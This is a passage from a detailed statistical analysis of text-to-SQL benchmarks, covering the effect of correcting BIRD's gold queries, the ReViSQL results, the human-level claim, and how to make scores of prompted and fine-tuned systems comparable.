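This interval is too wide for judging the effect of the corrections, because each system answered the same 100 questions both times. A paired comparison uses only the questions on which the result changed. Suppose b answers turn from wrong to right and c turn from right to wrong. If the corrections had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, so b − c would average zero and have a standard deviation of √(b + c). Dividing gives

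z ≈ (b − c) / √(b + c),

and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be due to chance.

For six systems, the study gives at least one of the two counts, and the change in the score gives the other:

| System | Turned right (b) | Turned wrong (c) | Change | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC-SQL | 20 | 3 | +17 | 3.5 |
| CHESS | 26 | 7 | +19 | 3.3 |
| Contextual-SQL | 12 | 14 | −2 | −0.4 |
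| OpenSearch-SQL | 12 | 14 | −2 | −0.4 |
| DTS-SQL | 7 | 11 | −4 | −0.9 |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 9 | 13 | −4 | −0.9 |

(For CHESS, the paper lists only four answers that turned wrong on corrected questions. The other three must be on questions without corrections, perhaps because CHESS wrote different queries when it ran again.)

The gains of CHESS and MAC-SQL are clear, even allowing for their being among the largest of 16 changes. None of the four losses is clear. An average of 24.4 answers changed per system, so z typically reaches 2 only when a score rises or falls by about ten points. Eight systems gained more than that. The evidence that errors lowered scores is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they raised any.

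Ranks are even less certain than scores because many systems scored close together. Ten of the 16 scored between 56 and 62 on the original questions, and eight scored between 68 and 71 on the corrected ones. GSR fell nine places to 13th, although its score rose by two points. Three more right answers on the corrected questions would have put it in 7th place.

This also affects the correlation of 0.32. The squared rank differences behind it sum to 461 (tied systems share the average of their ranks), and GSR and OpenSearch-SQL account for 39% of that total, although neither system's score changed by more than two points. With only 16 systems, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 0.7 for this correlation and from about 0.6 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.85. The corrections probably disturbed the ranking more than drawing a sample of 100 did, but it is hard to say by how much.

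Some reversals are reliable. CHESS went from nine points behind OpenSearch-SQL to 12 ahead. *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, an earlier paper by Jin and colleagues on five of the systems, lists the questions on which each of these two systems' results changed. On seven of them, CHESS's answer went from being marked wrong to right and OpenSearch-SQL's from right to wrong. A paired test of the 21-point swing gives a z of about 3, so the corrections almost certainly helped CHESS more. By contrast, only two questions separate 7th place from 11th.

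Wretblad and colleagues had also found that corrections change the ranking. They tested DIN-SQL and MAC-SQL on GPT-3.5, along with zero-shot GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. MAC-SQL was slightly ahead on the original questions, but after they corrected the gold queries, its score fell and even zero-shot GPT-3.5 overtook both pipelines. In the 2026 study, by contrast, the same kind of correction raised MAC-SQL's score by 12 points. The earlier test was a single run on 106 questions about one database, with a weaker base model, so either result may be a poor guide to how MAC-SQL performs elsewhere.

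### Do wrong gold queries favor fine-tuned systems?

Fine-tuned systems learn the habits of the annotators who wrote their training data. If systems trained on BIRD also learned the annotators' mistakes, correcting the test questions should help prompted systems more than fine-tuned ones.

As predicted, the 12 prompted systems gained more on average (10.2 points) than the four fine-tuned systems (2.0 points). OmniSQL, which was trained mostly on synthetic data, gained the most of the four. When the researchers corrected only the gold queries, the average gains were 9.5 points for the prompted systems and 3.5 for the fine-tuned ones.

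The base model could explain much of this difference, though. The ten systems that use GPT-4o gained 11.1 points on average, and the other six gained 3.2. CodeS and DTS-SQL, the two fine-tuned systems that got worse, have much smaller base models. A weaker model makes more real mistakes, so fewer of its rejected answers turn out to be right after all. Four systems build on Qwen coder models with 32 billion parameters, which makes them easier to compare:

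| System | Use | Change after correction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-SQL | prompted | +13 |
| OmniSQL | fine-tuned | +9 |
| CSC-SQL | fine-tuned | +7 |
| Contextual-SQL | prompted | −2 |

The two fine-tuned systems fall between the two prompted ones. Contextual-SQL combines prompting with a separate scoring model, "ctx-bird-reward", which chooses among its candidate queries. The model's name suggests that its developers trained it on BIRD. If so, it may give higher scores to queries that resemble the annotators' work.

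The AI reviewer, SAR-Agent, may also have influenced the results. It runs on o3, an OpenAI model like GPT-4o, and the researchers revised each question up to three times to reach agreement with it. ROSE, which uses o3 as its judge, raises the same concern, but in the SAR-Agent study the researchers made the final decisions, which limits the risk.

The most specific evidence concerns the keyword DISTINCT, which removes duplicates. Suppose the receptionist asks how many owners in Leith have a pet:

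```
SELECT COUNT(owner.owner_id)
FROM owner JOIN pet ON pet.owner_id = owner.owner_id
WHERE owner.town = 'Leith'
```

This query returns 3, because Amara has two pets and the join lists her twice. The correct query uses `COUNT(DISTINCT owner.owner_id)` and returns 2.

BIRD's annotators left out DISTINCT in this way on five of the 100 questions. CHESS had originally lost the point on all five and gained it after the correction. CodeS had made the annotators' mistake on two of the five and lost those points. This is what one would expect if CodeS had learned the habit from BIRD's training set, but there are reasons for doubt:

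- OpenSearch-SQL made the same mistake on four of the five questions, and it is a prompted system. It may have picked up the habit from the examples in its prompt, or GPT-4o may simply make this mistake often.
- On another of the five, CodeS's answer turned from wrong to right, so it did not always follow the annotators.
- CodeS gained two points, from 56 to 58, when the researchers corrected only the gold queries. If its score had depended on repeating errors in those queries, it should have fallen.

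CodeS's overall loss comes from questions where the researchers changed the question or hint as well as the gold query. On these, three of its answers went from wrong to right and ten from right to wrong. The reworded questions often had more detailed instructions, and CodeS may have had trouble with the new wording. That would be a weakness, but a different one from learning the annotators' mistakes.

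The study shows that errors in BIRD caused many correct answers from prompted systems to be marked wrong, and that a fine-tuned system sometimes made the same mistakes as the annotators. It does not show that training caused the system's mistakes, because Jin and colleagues audited the development set but not the training set. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) notes that text-to-SQL training data remains largely unchecked.

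A better test would be to train the same model once on faulty answers and once on corrected ones. Daniel Kang, one of the four researchers, describes a small experiment like this in the slides for a talk, *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks Are Broken*. The team trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by reinforcement learning on 164 Mini-Dev questions, using either the original gold queries, 53.3% of which were wrong, or corrected ones. On 91 other questions, the model trained on the original queries scored about 5% lower. In one test answer, it left out DISTINCT, just as an annotator had done in a training question. This is more direct evidence that a model can learn such a habit, but it is a single example, and a 5% difference on 91 questions is at most four or five answers.

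## ReViSQL against frontier models, 2026

Daniel Kang's experiment with 164 questions suggested that correcting gold queries before training makes a model more accurate. Yuxuan Zhu, Kang and the two other researchers behind the BIRD audit tested this with fifteen times as many questions. They released the results in March 2026 as *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, and heavily revised the paper in August. Their system, ReViSQL, is an open model fine-tuned on corrected data. They report that it beats pipelines running on a newer general model and reaches human-level accuracy. Thinking Machines, whose service they used to train it, reported in August that ReViSQL also beats two frontier general models, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5.

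### Correcting the training data

Zhu and colleagues drew about 2,500 questions at random from BIRD's training set. An AI reviewer built on o3 looked for errors in each one. A SQL expert checked each question against a checklist before reading the AI's report, and then drafted a correction. A second expert rejected about 16% of the first drafts, and some questions took four rounds. The researchers called the resulting 2,462 examples BIRD-Verified in March and renamed them BIRD-Platinum in August.

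They found at least one error in 61.1% of the questions and a wrong gold query in 52.1%. For example, one question asks about tweets with over 1,000 likes, but its gold query returns those with more than 10. The AI reviewer was right in 90.6% of its reports but found only 24.5% of the errors. The researchers had used the same kind of reviewer to audit BIRD's Mini-Dev set, so the corrected version of that set may still contain errors the reviewer missed.

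### Training and answering

The March model, ReViSQL-235B, builds on Qwen3-235B-A22B, and the main August model builds on Kimi-K2.6. Both base models have open weights. The March prompt was one-shot. The model can use up to five turns to run trial queries and read the results before it gives a final answer. For the receptionist's question, it might first list the values in `town` to see how the database spells "Leith". The system can also write several candidate queries and choose among them, which it did in August by self-consistency.

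Training uses RLVR and rewards each query that returns the gold result. In August the researchers made two changes for the Kimi model.

The first lowers the reward for queries that match the gold result by chance. A program called VeriEQL searches for a small database, with at most two rows per table, on which the model's query and the gold query give different results. If it finds one, the reward falls from 1 to 0.8. Suppose the model writes four queries for the receptionist's question, three of them correct and one with `> 5` instead of `>= 5`. All four return Biscuit and Pickle, so the ordinary reward gives each of them 1. VeriEQL can construct a database with a five-year-old pet in Leith, which the faulty query misses, and the rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0.8. The faulty query's reward is now below the average of 0.95, so training makes that query less probable.

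The penalty works less well while the model is still weak. If one query is correct, one has `> 5` and two fail outright, the average score is 0.45. The faulty query still scores well above that average, so training makes it more probable.

In a pilot run, VeriEQL rejected 32.8% of the queries that had earned the ordinary reward. Thinking Machines concludes that nearly one reward in three reinforced a wrong query. That conclusion may be too strong, because two queries can differ only on data the real database would never hold.

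The other change makes the model restate each of BIRD's hints as a requirement and later check its final query against it. The model loses 0.1 for leaving out either step. The scoring program checks only whether these passages are present, not whether they are right. Even so, failures caused by ignoring a hint fell from 8 of 33 to 1 of 23 in pilot tests.

### The scores and their stages

The main evaluation set, Arcwise-Plat-SQL, has 498 questions from BIRD's Mini-Dev. It corrects 80 gold queries but keeps the original questions and hints, including the unclear ones. In March, ReViSQL-235B scored 88.36% with 5 candidates per question and 93.17% with 129. OpenSearch-SQL, a prompted pipeline that the ReViSQL team reran with GPT-5.2, scored 83.33%.

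These are the August results on the same set:

| System | Candidates | EX (%) | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReViSQL-K2.6 | 16 | 92.97 | $0.56 |
| ReViSQL-K2.6 | 1 | 91.37 | $0.035 |
| ReViSQL-235B | 1 | 87.34 | $0.0077 |
| OpenSearch-SQL, GPT-5.2 | set by the pipeline | 82.93 | $0.056 |
| GenaSQL, GPT-5.2 | set by the pipeline | 81.73 | $0.063 |
| Contextual-SQL, 32B model | set by the pipeline | 75.10 | $0.38 |
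| SHARE, GPT-5.2 | set by the pipeline | 71.29 | $0.0056 |
| CSC-SQL, 32B model | set by the pipeline | 71.08 | $0.0029 |

The Thinking Machines post uses the name "ReViSQL-K2.6" for three different scores, which makes them easy to confuse. A model trained on the corrected data with the ordinary reward scores 88.55%. Adding both reward changes raises this to 91.37%, still with one answer per question. The 91.37% model reaches the 92.97% in the table, the score above 92.96%, by voting over 16 samples, without further training.

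There is much less evidence on the two frontier models. The post says only that they "can score in the mid-80s", and its text gives no exact scores, prompts or numbers of samples. If they scored about 85%, ReViSQL-K2.6 with one answer per question would lead by about 6 points, or roughly three standard errors. The version trained with the ordinary reward would lead by 3.5 points, which could be due to chance.

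ReViSQL-K2.6 also beats the two models "at 12–15% of their cost", according to the post, but the post doesn't specify which ReViSQL cost this refers to. If it means the $0.035 for a single answer, the frontier models cost about $0.23 to $0.29 per question. If it means the $0.56 for 16 samples, they cost about $3.73 to $4.67.

These scores are not comparable with those on the BIRD leaderboard, which come from different questions with uncorrected gold queries. The researchers did not run Gemini-SQL2 on their set.

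### What the comparison controls

Pipelines from 2024 and 2025 often look weak because their published scores come from older models. Zhu and colleagues reran OpenSearch-SQL and GenaSQL with GPT-5.2 in place of GPT-4o and other older models, and had SHARE correct queries written by GPT-5.2. This removes much of the advantage that a 2026 base model would otherwise give ReViSQL, but it may not remove all of it, since the pipelines' developers designed their prompts for other models.

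The choice of pipelines is harder to defend. The five in the table were the strongest open-source entries on BIRD's leaderboard on 1 May 2026, but the same researchers had shown that this ranking is unreliable. The five do not include CHESS, which tied for first place on their 100 corrected questions.

The ReViSQL paper also tested GPT-5.2 without a pipeline, with the same prompt, database access and voting procedure as ReViSQL-K2.6. This is fairer than the usual comparison between a trained model with voting and a general model that answers once. ReViSQL-K2.6 led every other model tested this way by at least 12.7 points at the same number of candidates. With 16 candidates, GPT-5.2 therefore scored at most about 80.3%.

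GPT-5.2's score is surprisingly low, slightly below what Kimi-K2.6 scored before any training. One possible reason is a limit of 3,072 output tokens per turn. Zhu and colleagues set this limit for their own models and ran GPT-5.2 with the same inference settings. A model that reasons at length before answering could run out of tokens, as several did in the tests by Fu and colleagues.

### Accuracy at equal cost

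Zhu and colleagues plot accuracy against cost per question, which helps because almost any system can gain a few points of accuracy by sampling more.

With one sample per question, ReViSQL-K2.6 costs 37% less than OpenSearch-SQL and scores 8.4 points higher, a difference of 42 questions. With 16 samples, it costs ten times as much as OpenSearch-SQL. The extra samples add 1.6 points for another $0.525 per question, or about $33 for each additional correct answer.

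The headline result from March is also expensive. The August paper gives a cost of $0.0077 per answer for ReViSQL-235B, so 5 candidates would cost about 4 cents and 129 about a dollar. With 5 candidates, the system is 5.0 points more accurate than OpenSearch-SQL and would cost a little less. With 129, it is 9.8 points more accurate than OpenSearch-SQL but would cost roughly 18 times as much.

The researchers calculated these costs from official prices for closed models and, for open models, the lowest price among four hosting companies. A company with stricter requirements for its host might pay more. The figures also leave out the cost of training and of the experts' work, which included two to four rounds of manual correction for each training question. This adds far more to the cost of each question for a company that asks a few hundred than for one that asks millions.

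### The same algorithm on original and corrected data

The best-controlled experiment trains the same base model with the same algorithm on either BIRD's original training set or the corrected one. In March, training on the corrected set gave single-answer accuracy 8.2 to 13.9 points higher than training on the original. In the August tests with Qwen3-235B, the gain was 16.1 points on Arcwise-Plat-SQL and 11.0 on Arcwise-Plat-Full, which also corrects the questions and hints.

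The August paper repeats the experiment with Kimi-K2.6 and includes the model before training. Some of these scores follow from the differences that it reports:

| Training of Kimi-K2.6 | Arcwise-Plat-SQL, EX (%) | Arcwise-Plat-Full, EX (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3 | 84.9 |
| Original data, with the reward changes | 74.3 | 79.9 |
| Corrected data, ordinary reward | 88.6 | 90.0 |
| Corrected data, with the reward changes | 91.4 | 93.8 |

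Fine-tuning Kimi-K2.6 on BIRD's original data lowered its score by 7.0 points, although that set is 3.8 times as large as the corrected one. Databricks had reported a gain of 6.0 points from fine-tuning on BIRD, but it used BIRD's uncorrected development set, where a model can score higher by repeating the annotators' mistakes. Databricks also used a weaker model, which flawed training data could harm less. Still, whether fine-tuning on BIRD appears to help may depend on whether the gold queries in the evaluation are right.

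For example, a model trained on the original data used DISTINCT correctly on only 5 of the 30 questions that required it. This is stronger evidence than the single answer from Kang's earlier experiment, though a count for the same model before training would show how much of the DISTINCT habit came from BIRD.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of correcting the gold queries, because the experts also corrected questions, hints and a few schema descriptions, and changed the scoring rule for some questions. For example, if a question asks for any two papers by an author, any two correct ones now count.

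### Is 92.96% the human level?

The human score of 92.96% comes from people who answered BIRD's original test questions. Zhu and colleagues did not test anyone on Arcwise-Plat-SQL. They reasonably describe the score as a "proxy" for human accuracy, but they use "Human-Level" in their title without that qualification.

Li and colleagues, who created BIRD, measured human accuracy while building the benchmark. They split the data into ten batches. Their SQL annotators, who were data engineers and database students, wrote queries for the first eight, and experts corrected the mistakes. These batches became the training and development sets. The annotators then answered the last two batches, the test set, without help, and the human score comes from their first answers. Afterwards the annotators and experts worked through the same questions again to settle the gold queries.

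The annotators who scored 92.96% had therefore already practised on thousands of BIRD questions with feedback, and they had helped write the gold queries. Their score partly measures how consistently they followed their own conventions. In Mini-Dev, 80 of the 498 gold queries (16.1%) needed correcting even with the questions left unchanged. As a rough calculation, if the test set had the same share of wrong gold queries, and correct answers failed on all of those questions, someone who answered everything correctly would have scored about 84%. The annotators scored nine points more, so they had probably made many of the same mistakes in their first answers as in the final gold queries.

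Human accuracy on Arcwise-Plat-SQL could then be lower than 92.96%, because such mistakes would now lower the score. It could also be higher if the people were careful experts whose correct answers BIRD would have rejected. Measuring it would require SQL experts who had not worked on the corrections to answer the 498 questions with the same hints and database access as the model.

Even if 92.96% were the right figure, the margins above it would be tiny. It equals 462.9 correct answers out of 498. ReViSQL-235B's 93.17% equals 464, about one question more. ReViSQL-K2.6's 92.97%, an average over five rounds of voting, equals 463, less than a tenth of a question more. OpenSearch-SQL's own score changed by two questions between the March and August runs.

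Thinking Machines nevertheless writes that the model "exceeds the human mark". The August paper more cautiously describes the model as "statistically indistinguishable from the human proxy", and gives a 95% confidence interval of 90.4% to 94.9% for the 16-sample score. The true interval is probably wider, since the questions come from only 11 databases.

With so few questions, a system can also easily count as "indistinguishable". The researchers test whether its score is significantly below the human proxy of 92.96%, and on 498 questions any score above about 91% passes. That includes the single-answer score of 91.37%, which is 1.6 points below the proxy and arguably the closest match to the human test, in which the annotators' first answers counted. The result does separate ReViSQL-K2.6 from the pipelines, which all score clearly below the proxy.

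The post also claims a lower cost than humans but gives no figure for human work. For comparison, BIRD paid its annotators $1 per SQL query in 2022 and 2023.

The human score comes from the leaderboard's test questions, on which the best system was still 11 points behind in August 2026. A ReViSQL score on that test set would be more directly comparable with the human one, but a model trained to avoid the annotators' mistakes would lose points wherever the gold query contains one.

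### Shared conventions in training and evaluation

Jin, Zhu, Choi and Kang corrected ReViSQL's training data and also finished the corrections to the evaluation set that Arcwise had begun. The two sets have different questions and databases, but ReViSQL can still learn the group's conventions, as T5 learned those of Spider's annotators.

The checklist for ReViSQL's training data covers ties, duplicates and missing values. For example, if a question is about the film with the most ratings, the corrected query returns every film that ties for first place. BIRD's original annotators disagreed on such matters. According to Li and colleagues, some thought that a list of names or cities should never repeat a value, while others removed duplicates only if the question specified "different" ones. ReViSQL was trained on 2,462 examples that follow one group's conventions, which GPT-5.2 has to guess.

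Zhu and colleagues examined 64 ReViSQL-K2.6 answers marked wrong on the two corrected sets and judged 44 of them to be reasonable readings of an ambiguous question, which suggests that the score often depends on which reading the benchmark accepts. For example, one question asks about "Fresno schools", and Fresno is both a city and a county. Of the 20 real mistakes, 12 left out a condition that the database requires, such as one excluding rows that describe a school district instead of a school.

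The researchers did not examine the other systems' wrong answers in this way. As with Codex in 2022, checking only one system's wrong answers can't show which system would gain more from lenient grading. General models could well gain more, as GPT-5 did when Pei and colleagues rescored BIRD's Mini-Dev.

The results on Arcwise-Plat-Full partly support this. With clearer questions and hints, ReViSQL-235B's lead over OpenSearch-SQL shrinks from 4.4 points to 0.6, or three questions. ReViSQL-K2.6's lead shrinks from 8.4 points to 5.6, which is still too large to put down to chance. So part of ReViSQL's advantage comes from working out what BIRD's less clear questions were meant to ask. This skill is useful but may not carry over to a company whose staff are unclear in other ways.

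Some inexpensive tests would help measure the effect of shared conventions. The researchers could put their checklist in GPT-5.2's prompt, or have OpenSearch-SQL select its few-shot examples from the corrected training data. They could also report scores separately for the 80 questions with corrected gold queries and the other 418. If ReViSQL's lead were much larger on the 80, shared conventions would be a likely reason.

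### Transfer to Spider 2.0

Spider 2.0 avoids this problem because other people wrote its questions and gold queries. Zhu and colleagues tested ReViSQL-235B, trained with the ordinary reward, on the 135 Spider 2.0 tasks that use SQLite and on all 547 tasks in the Snow version. Training on the corrected BIRD data instead of the original raised its single-answer score by 11.8 points on the SQLite tasks and 14.0 on Snow. This is good evidence that the benefit of correcting the data isn't limited to the group's own conventions for BIRD.

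Other systems scored much closer to ReViSQL. On the SQLite tasks, ReViSQL-235B solved 37.0%, GenaSQL with GPT-5.2 solved 34.8% and OpenSearch-SQL with GPT-5.2 solved 34.1%. ReViSQL led GenaSQL by three tasks out of 135, and each score has a standard error of about 4 points. ReViSQL's advantage here is its cost, about an eighth of GenaSQL's. OpenSearch-SQL ran without its few-shot examples because Spider 2.0 has no training set, and it did worse with examples from BIRD and Spider.

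On Snow, ReViSQL-235B reached 55.6% by voting over 128 candidates, four tasks more than the 54.8% reached by AutoLink, an agent that uses a larger DeepSeek model. AutoLink's score comes from the Spider 2.0 website rather than a rerun, and Spider 2.0's data and gold queries have changed over time. Snow's database schemas did not fit into ReViSQL's input, so ReViSQL used a procedure from another agent, ReFoRCE, to remove irrelevant tables and columns. A separate program translated the model's trial queries into Snowflake's dialect.

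## How to make two scores comparable

A vet's practice choosing a system and a researcher studying training methods both want to know whether fine-tuning beats prompting, but they need different experiments. The controls depend on which of these questions they are asking:

| Question | Keep equal | May differ |
|---|---|---|
| Which method is better with this base model? | The model and its version, the labelled data, the information about the database, the tuning effort | Whether the labelled examples go into the prompt or change the weights |
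| Which method is better with this much labelled data? | Every labelled question used, including those used to choose prompts and settings | The base model and the computation |
| Which system is better at this cost per question? | Money or time per question | Everything else |

All three also need the same test questions, gold queries, external knowledge and scoring code.

Research on simpler tasks shows how much the base model can distort a comparison. Earlier studies had often compared a prompted GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, to fine-tuned models of about 350 million, and concluded that prompting copes better with unfamiliar data. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with seven sizes of one model family, OPT, and gave both methods the same 16 examples. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from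 another, on test pairs designed to mislead a model that relies on shared words. In one set of tests, a prompted 30-billion-parameter model beat a fine-tuned 125-million-parameter one by 11 points. When both methods used models of the same size, fine-tuning led by 12 points at 6.7 billion parameters and 11 at 13 billion, but trailed by 2 at 30 billion.

These were yes-or-no tasks, so the results don't show which method writes better SQL. Fine-tuning also benefited from a larger labelled set, which Mosbach and colleagues used to choose a checkpoint. They acknowledge that someone with that much data would do better to train on it.

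Labelled data is also hard to count because a model can generate more of it from a few examples. In *CodeS*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2024) started from 30 hand-annotated examples and used GPT-3.5 to help generate 4,901 training pairs for a bank's database and 5,427 for an academic one. A system prompted with the 30 originals and one fine-tuned on the generated pairs required the same annotation effort. That makes them comparable for a company short of annotators, but not for a researcher who wants to know what a model can learn from 30 examples.

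Comparing cost per question requires deciding how to count one-off costs. Suppose fine-tuning costs $2,000 and each answer then costs $0.005, while a prompted model costs $0.03 per answer. Fine-tuning saves $0.025 per question, so it recovers its initial cost after 80,000 questions.

### Labelled questions used to choose a prompt

DIN-SQL and DAIL-SQL are "tuned" few-shot systems in the sense of *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021), because their developers used many more labelled questions to design each prompt than they included in it. In "true" few-shot learning, the developer has only the few examples and must also use them to choose the prompt.

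They measured the difference on nine language models and 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. Each kind had five worked examples and about a dozen candidate prompts. To choose a prompt from the five examples alone, a program put four of them in the prompt, checked the probability the model assigned to the correct answer to the fifth, and repeated this with each example left out in turn. Prompts chosen this way were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best prompt, which required many more labelled questions to identify. With the largest GPT-3, the method found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice.

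Perez and colleagues conclude that a tuned few-shot system should be compared with a model trained on the same total amount of data. Codex's zero-shot prompt was the best of eleven on Spider's 1,034 development questions, so by this rule Codex with that prompt should be compared with a model fine-tuned on about a thousand questions. Both should then be scored on a separate set of questions.

This rule is right for comparing methods with a given amount of labelled data, because a developer who has a thousand labelled questions can use them either to train a model or to choose among eleven prompts. It may seem harsh on Codex, since choosing a prompt extracts much less from the questions than training does. For someone who has only five examples, the relevant score is the lower one from true few-shot learning.

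To avoid choosing and scoring on the same questions, a team can set aside 20 of the 146 databases in Spider's training set, use them to choose both the prompt and the fine-tuning settings, and then run each finished system once on the development set. It should set aside whole databases, as Spider's own split does.

### Equal tuning effort

Separate questions remove the bias in the score, but a team that tries more settings will still tend to end up with a better system. In *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019), the proposed remedy is to report the expected best score for each number of trials. If a team has tried settings at random and recorded a score V for each, the estimate for the best of n trials is

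E[best of n] = Σ v · (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ),

where the sum covers the different scores v, and P is the share of recorded scores that meet the condition. The part in brackets is the chance that v is the highest of n scores drawn from the record.

Five of the Codex prompts from 2022 differed only in the number of sample rows, and scored 59.9, 63.3, 64.8, 65.3 and 67.0 EX. If each trial picks one of these scores at random, with repeats allowed, the expected best score from two trials is 65.4. This is a weighted sum of the five scores, in which the highest has a weight of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 and the lowest has a weight of 0.2² = 0.04.

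This is slightly too low, as Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) show in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, because the formula can draw the same trial twice. Their correction uses only different trials. Of the ten possible pairs of prompts, 67.0 is the higher score in four, 65.3 in three, 64.8 in two and 63.3 in one, which gives

(4 × 67.0 + 3 × 65.3 + 2 × 64.8 + 63.3) / 10 = 65.7.

Now suppose an invented fine-tuned model scores 52, 60, 66, 69 and 70 with five different learning rates. The corrected estimates are:

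| Trials | Codex, five prompts | Fine-tuned model, five learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.1 | 63.4 |
| 2 | 65.7 | 67.9 |
| 3 | 66.3 | 69.3 |
| 5 | 67.0 | 70.0 |

The two methods score about the same with one trial each, but fine-tuning wins with more trials. A team that tried all five prompts but only one learning rate would expect prompting to win by 3.6 points, while a team that tried all five learning rates but only one prompt would expect fine-tuning to win by 5.9 points.

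Dodge and colleagues found such reversals in real experiments. On a task of rating film reviews, a simple statistical model beat a neural network when each had fewer than ten trials, but lost when they had more. On a similar task, keeping a pretrained language model's weights fixed worked best with six hours to a day of computing, while fine-tuning them worked best with ten days.

A comparison with unequal effort is still useful if the system with fewer trials wins, because more trials would not have made it lose. If the system with more trials wins, either the method or the extra trials could explain the result.

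Giving each side the same number of trials is a reasonable start, but a prompt trial needs only a run over the development questions, while a fine-tuning trial also needs training, so equal money or computing time may be fairer. Neither approach accounts for earlier experience, such as knowing which learning rates usually work, and Dodge and colleagues concede that there may be "no simple way" to make a comparison fair. Their formula also assumes random, independent trials, but developers usually write each prompt after studying where the last one failed. At a minimum, a paper can state how many prompts and settings the team tried on each side, including those it discarded.

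### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge whether two scores are comparable:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, date of use, size if known, reasoning setting |
| Prompt | The full text for at least one question, including the schema and any sample values |
| Examples | Number in each prompt, size and source of the pool, how the system chooses them |
| Training data | Every dataset, including synthetic pairs and the model that wrote them |
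| Tuning | Number of prompts and settings tried, and the questions used to choose among them |
| Samples | Queries per question, temperature, and any further calls for repair or selection |
| External knowledge | Whether the system received the benchmark's hints |
| Data version | Split, release date and any questions left out |
| Scoring | The metric, and the script with its version |
| Outputs | The final query for every question |
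| Uncertainty | Standard error, number of questions and number of databases |
| Cost | Tokens, money and seconds per question, and the one-off cost of training |

Dodge and colleagues checked 50 language-processing papers from 2018 against a similar list, and none reported everything on it. Only 30% linked to code, and 10% gave the number of trials.

The outputs may be the most useful item, and they take almost no effort to publish. Other researchers can use them to rescore a system when someone corrects a gold query or proposes a better metric, and to make paired comparisons even after the model is no longer available.

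Miller suggests printing the standard error in brackets under each score and reporting a separate standard error for the difference between two systems. For models whose answers vary from run to run, he recommends answering each question several times and averaging the marks. Unlike self-consistency, this counts every answer towards the score. In an idealised case where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question reduce the variance of the score by a third and four reduce it by half. More answers can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Gao and colleagues avoided most of the randomness between runs by setting GPT-4's temperature to 0. Miller advises against doing that merely to reduce noise, because it can change the accuracy being measured.

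The usual formula for standard error fails on small test sets. If a system solves none of the 68 tasks in Spider2-DBT, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) finds that error bars calculated this way are usually far too narrow with fewer than a few hundred questions, and provides code for alternatives.

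Rankings of many systems need a further correction. Sixteen systems form 120 pairs, so even if all were equally good, about six pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's methods to any number of models. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that computes paired tests, clustered errors and this correction from a table of per-question results. When the library was applied to nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking could have been due to chance.

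There is no settled standard yet. NIST, the US standards agency, took comments on draft guidance until March 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

For scoring, a team can use Text2SQL-Eval, the toolkit by Hassanzadeh and colleagues, instead of writing another script. It accepts predictions from any system, so a team can score its own and a rival's with the same code. It includes BIRD's version of execution accuracy, so a team can report a score comparable with older ones alongside a more lenient one. It can also check a prediction against several gold queries and keep the best score. Another mode separates errors of logic from disagreements about columns by replacing the prediction's SELECT clause with the gold query's. For example, it would accept an answer to the receptionist's question that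 gave the right pets' `pet_id` numbers instead of their names. For any two systems, the toolkit lists the questions that only one got right, along with the difference in tokens and time.

### DAIL-SQL and CodeS on BIRD

In October 2023, the fine-tuned system SFT CodeS-15B entered BIRD's leaderboard with 60.37% on the test set. DAIL-SQL with GPT-4 followed four weeks later with 57.41%. The difference of 2.96 points may not show that fine-tuning beats prompting.

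Some things were equal. Both systems answered the same hidden questions with external knowledge, and BIRD's maintainers scored both. This matters because CodeS scored only 52.15% without the hints, which would have put it 5.3 points behind DAIL-SQL with them. But much else was different:

| | DAIL-SQL | SFT CodeS-15B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-4, size not disclosed | StarCoder, 15 billion parameters |
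| Further pretraining | none | 21.5 GB of SQL, other code and text |
| Labelled examples | a few similar ones in each prompt | fine-tuning on BIRD's 9,428 |
| Schema in the prompt | all tables | at most 6 tables with 10 columns each, chosen by a trained filter |
| Database values in the prompt | none in the version described for Spider | two per column, plus values that match the question |
| Queries per question | not listed on the leaderboard | 4, keeping the first that runs |

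The gap could also be partly due to chance. On 1,789 questions, the scores correspond to 1,080 and 1,027 correct answers, a difference of 53. Their standard errors are 1.16 and 1.17 points. For two independent scores, the standard error of the difference is

√(1.16² + 1.17²) ≈ 1.6 points,

so the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 6.2 and just includes zero.

Both systems answered the same questions, so this interval is probably too wide. If r is the correlation between their marks, the variance of the difference falls by 2r × 1.16 × 1.17. With r = 0.5, the interval would be 0.7 to 5.2, and it would exclude zero for any r above about 0.16. But the questions come from only 15 databases, and if this clustering raised the standard error by 30%, the interval for r = 0.5 would include zero again. CodeS led by 3.7 points on the development set, which covers 11 other databases, though both teams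 could see those questions while building their systems. CodeS was probably the more accurate system by BIRD's metric, but the published numbers can't establish this firmly.

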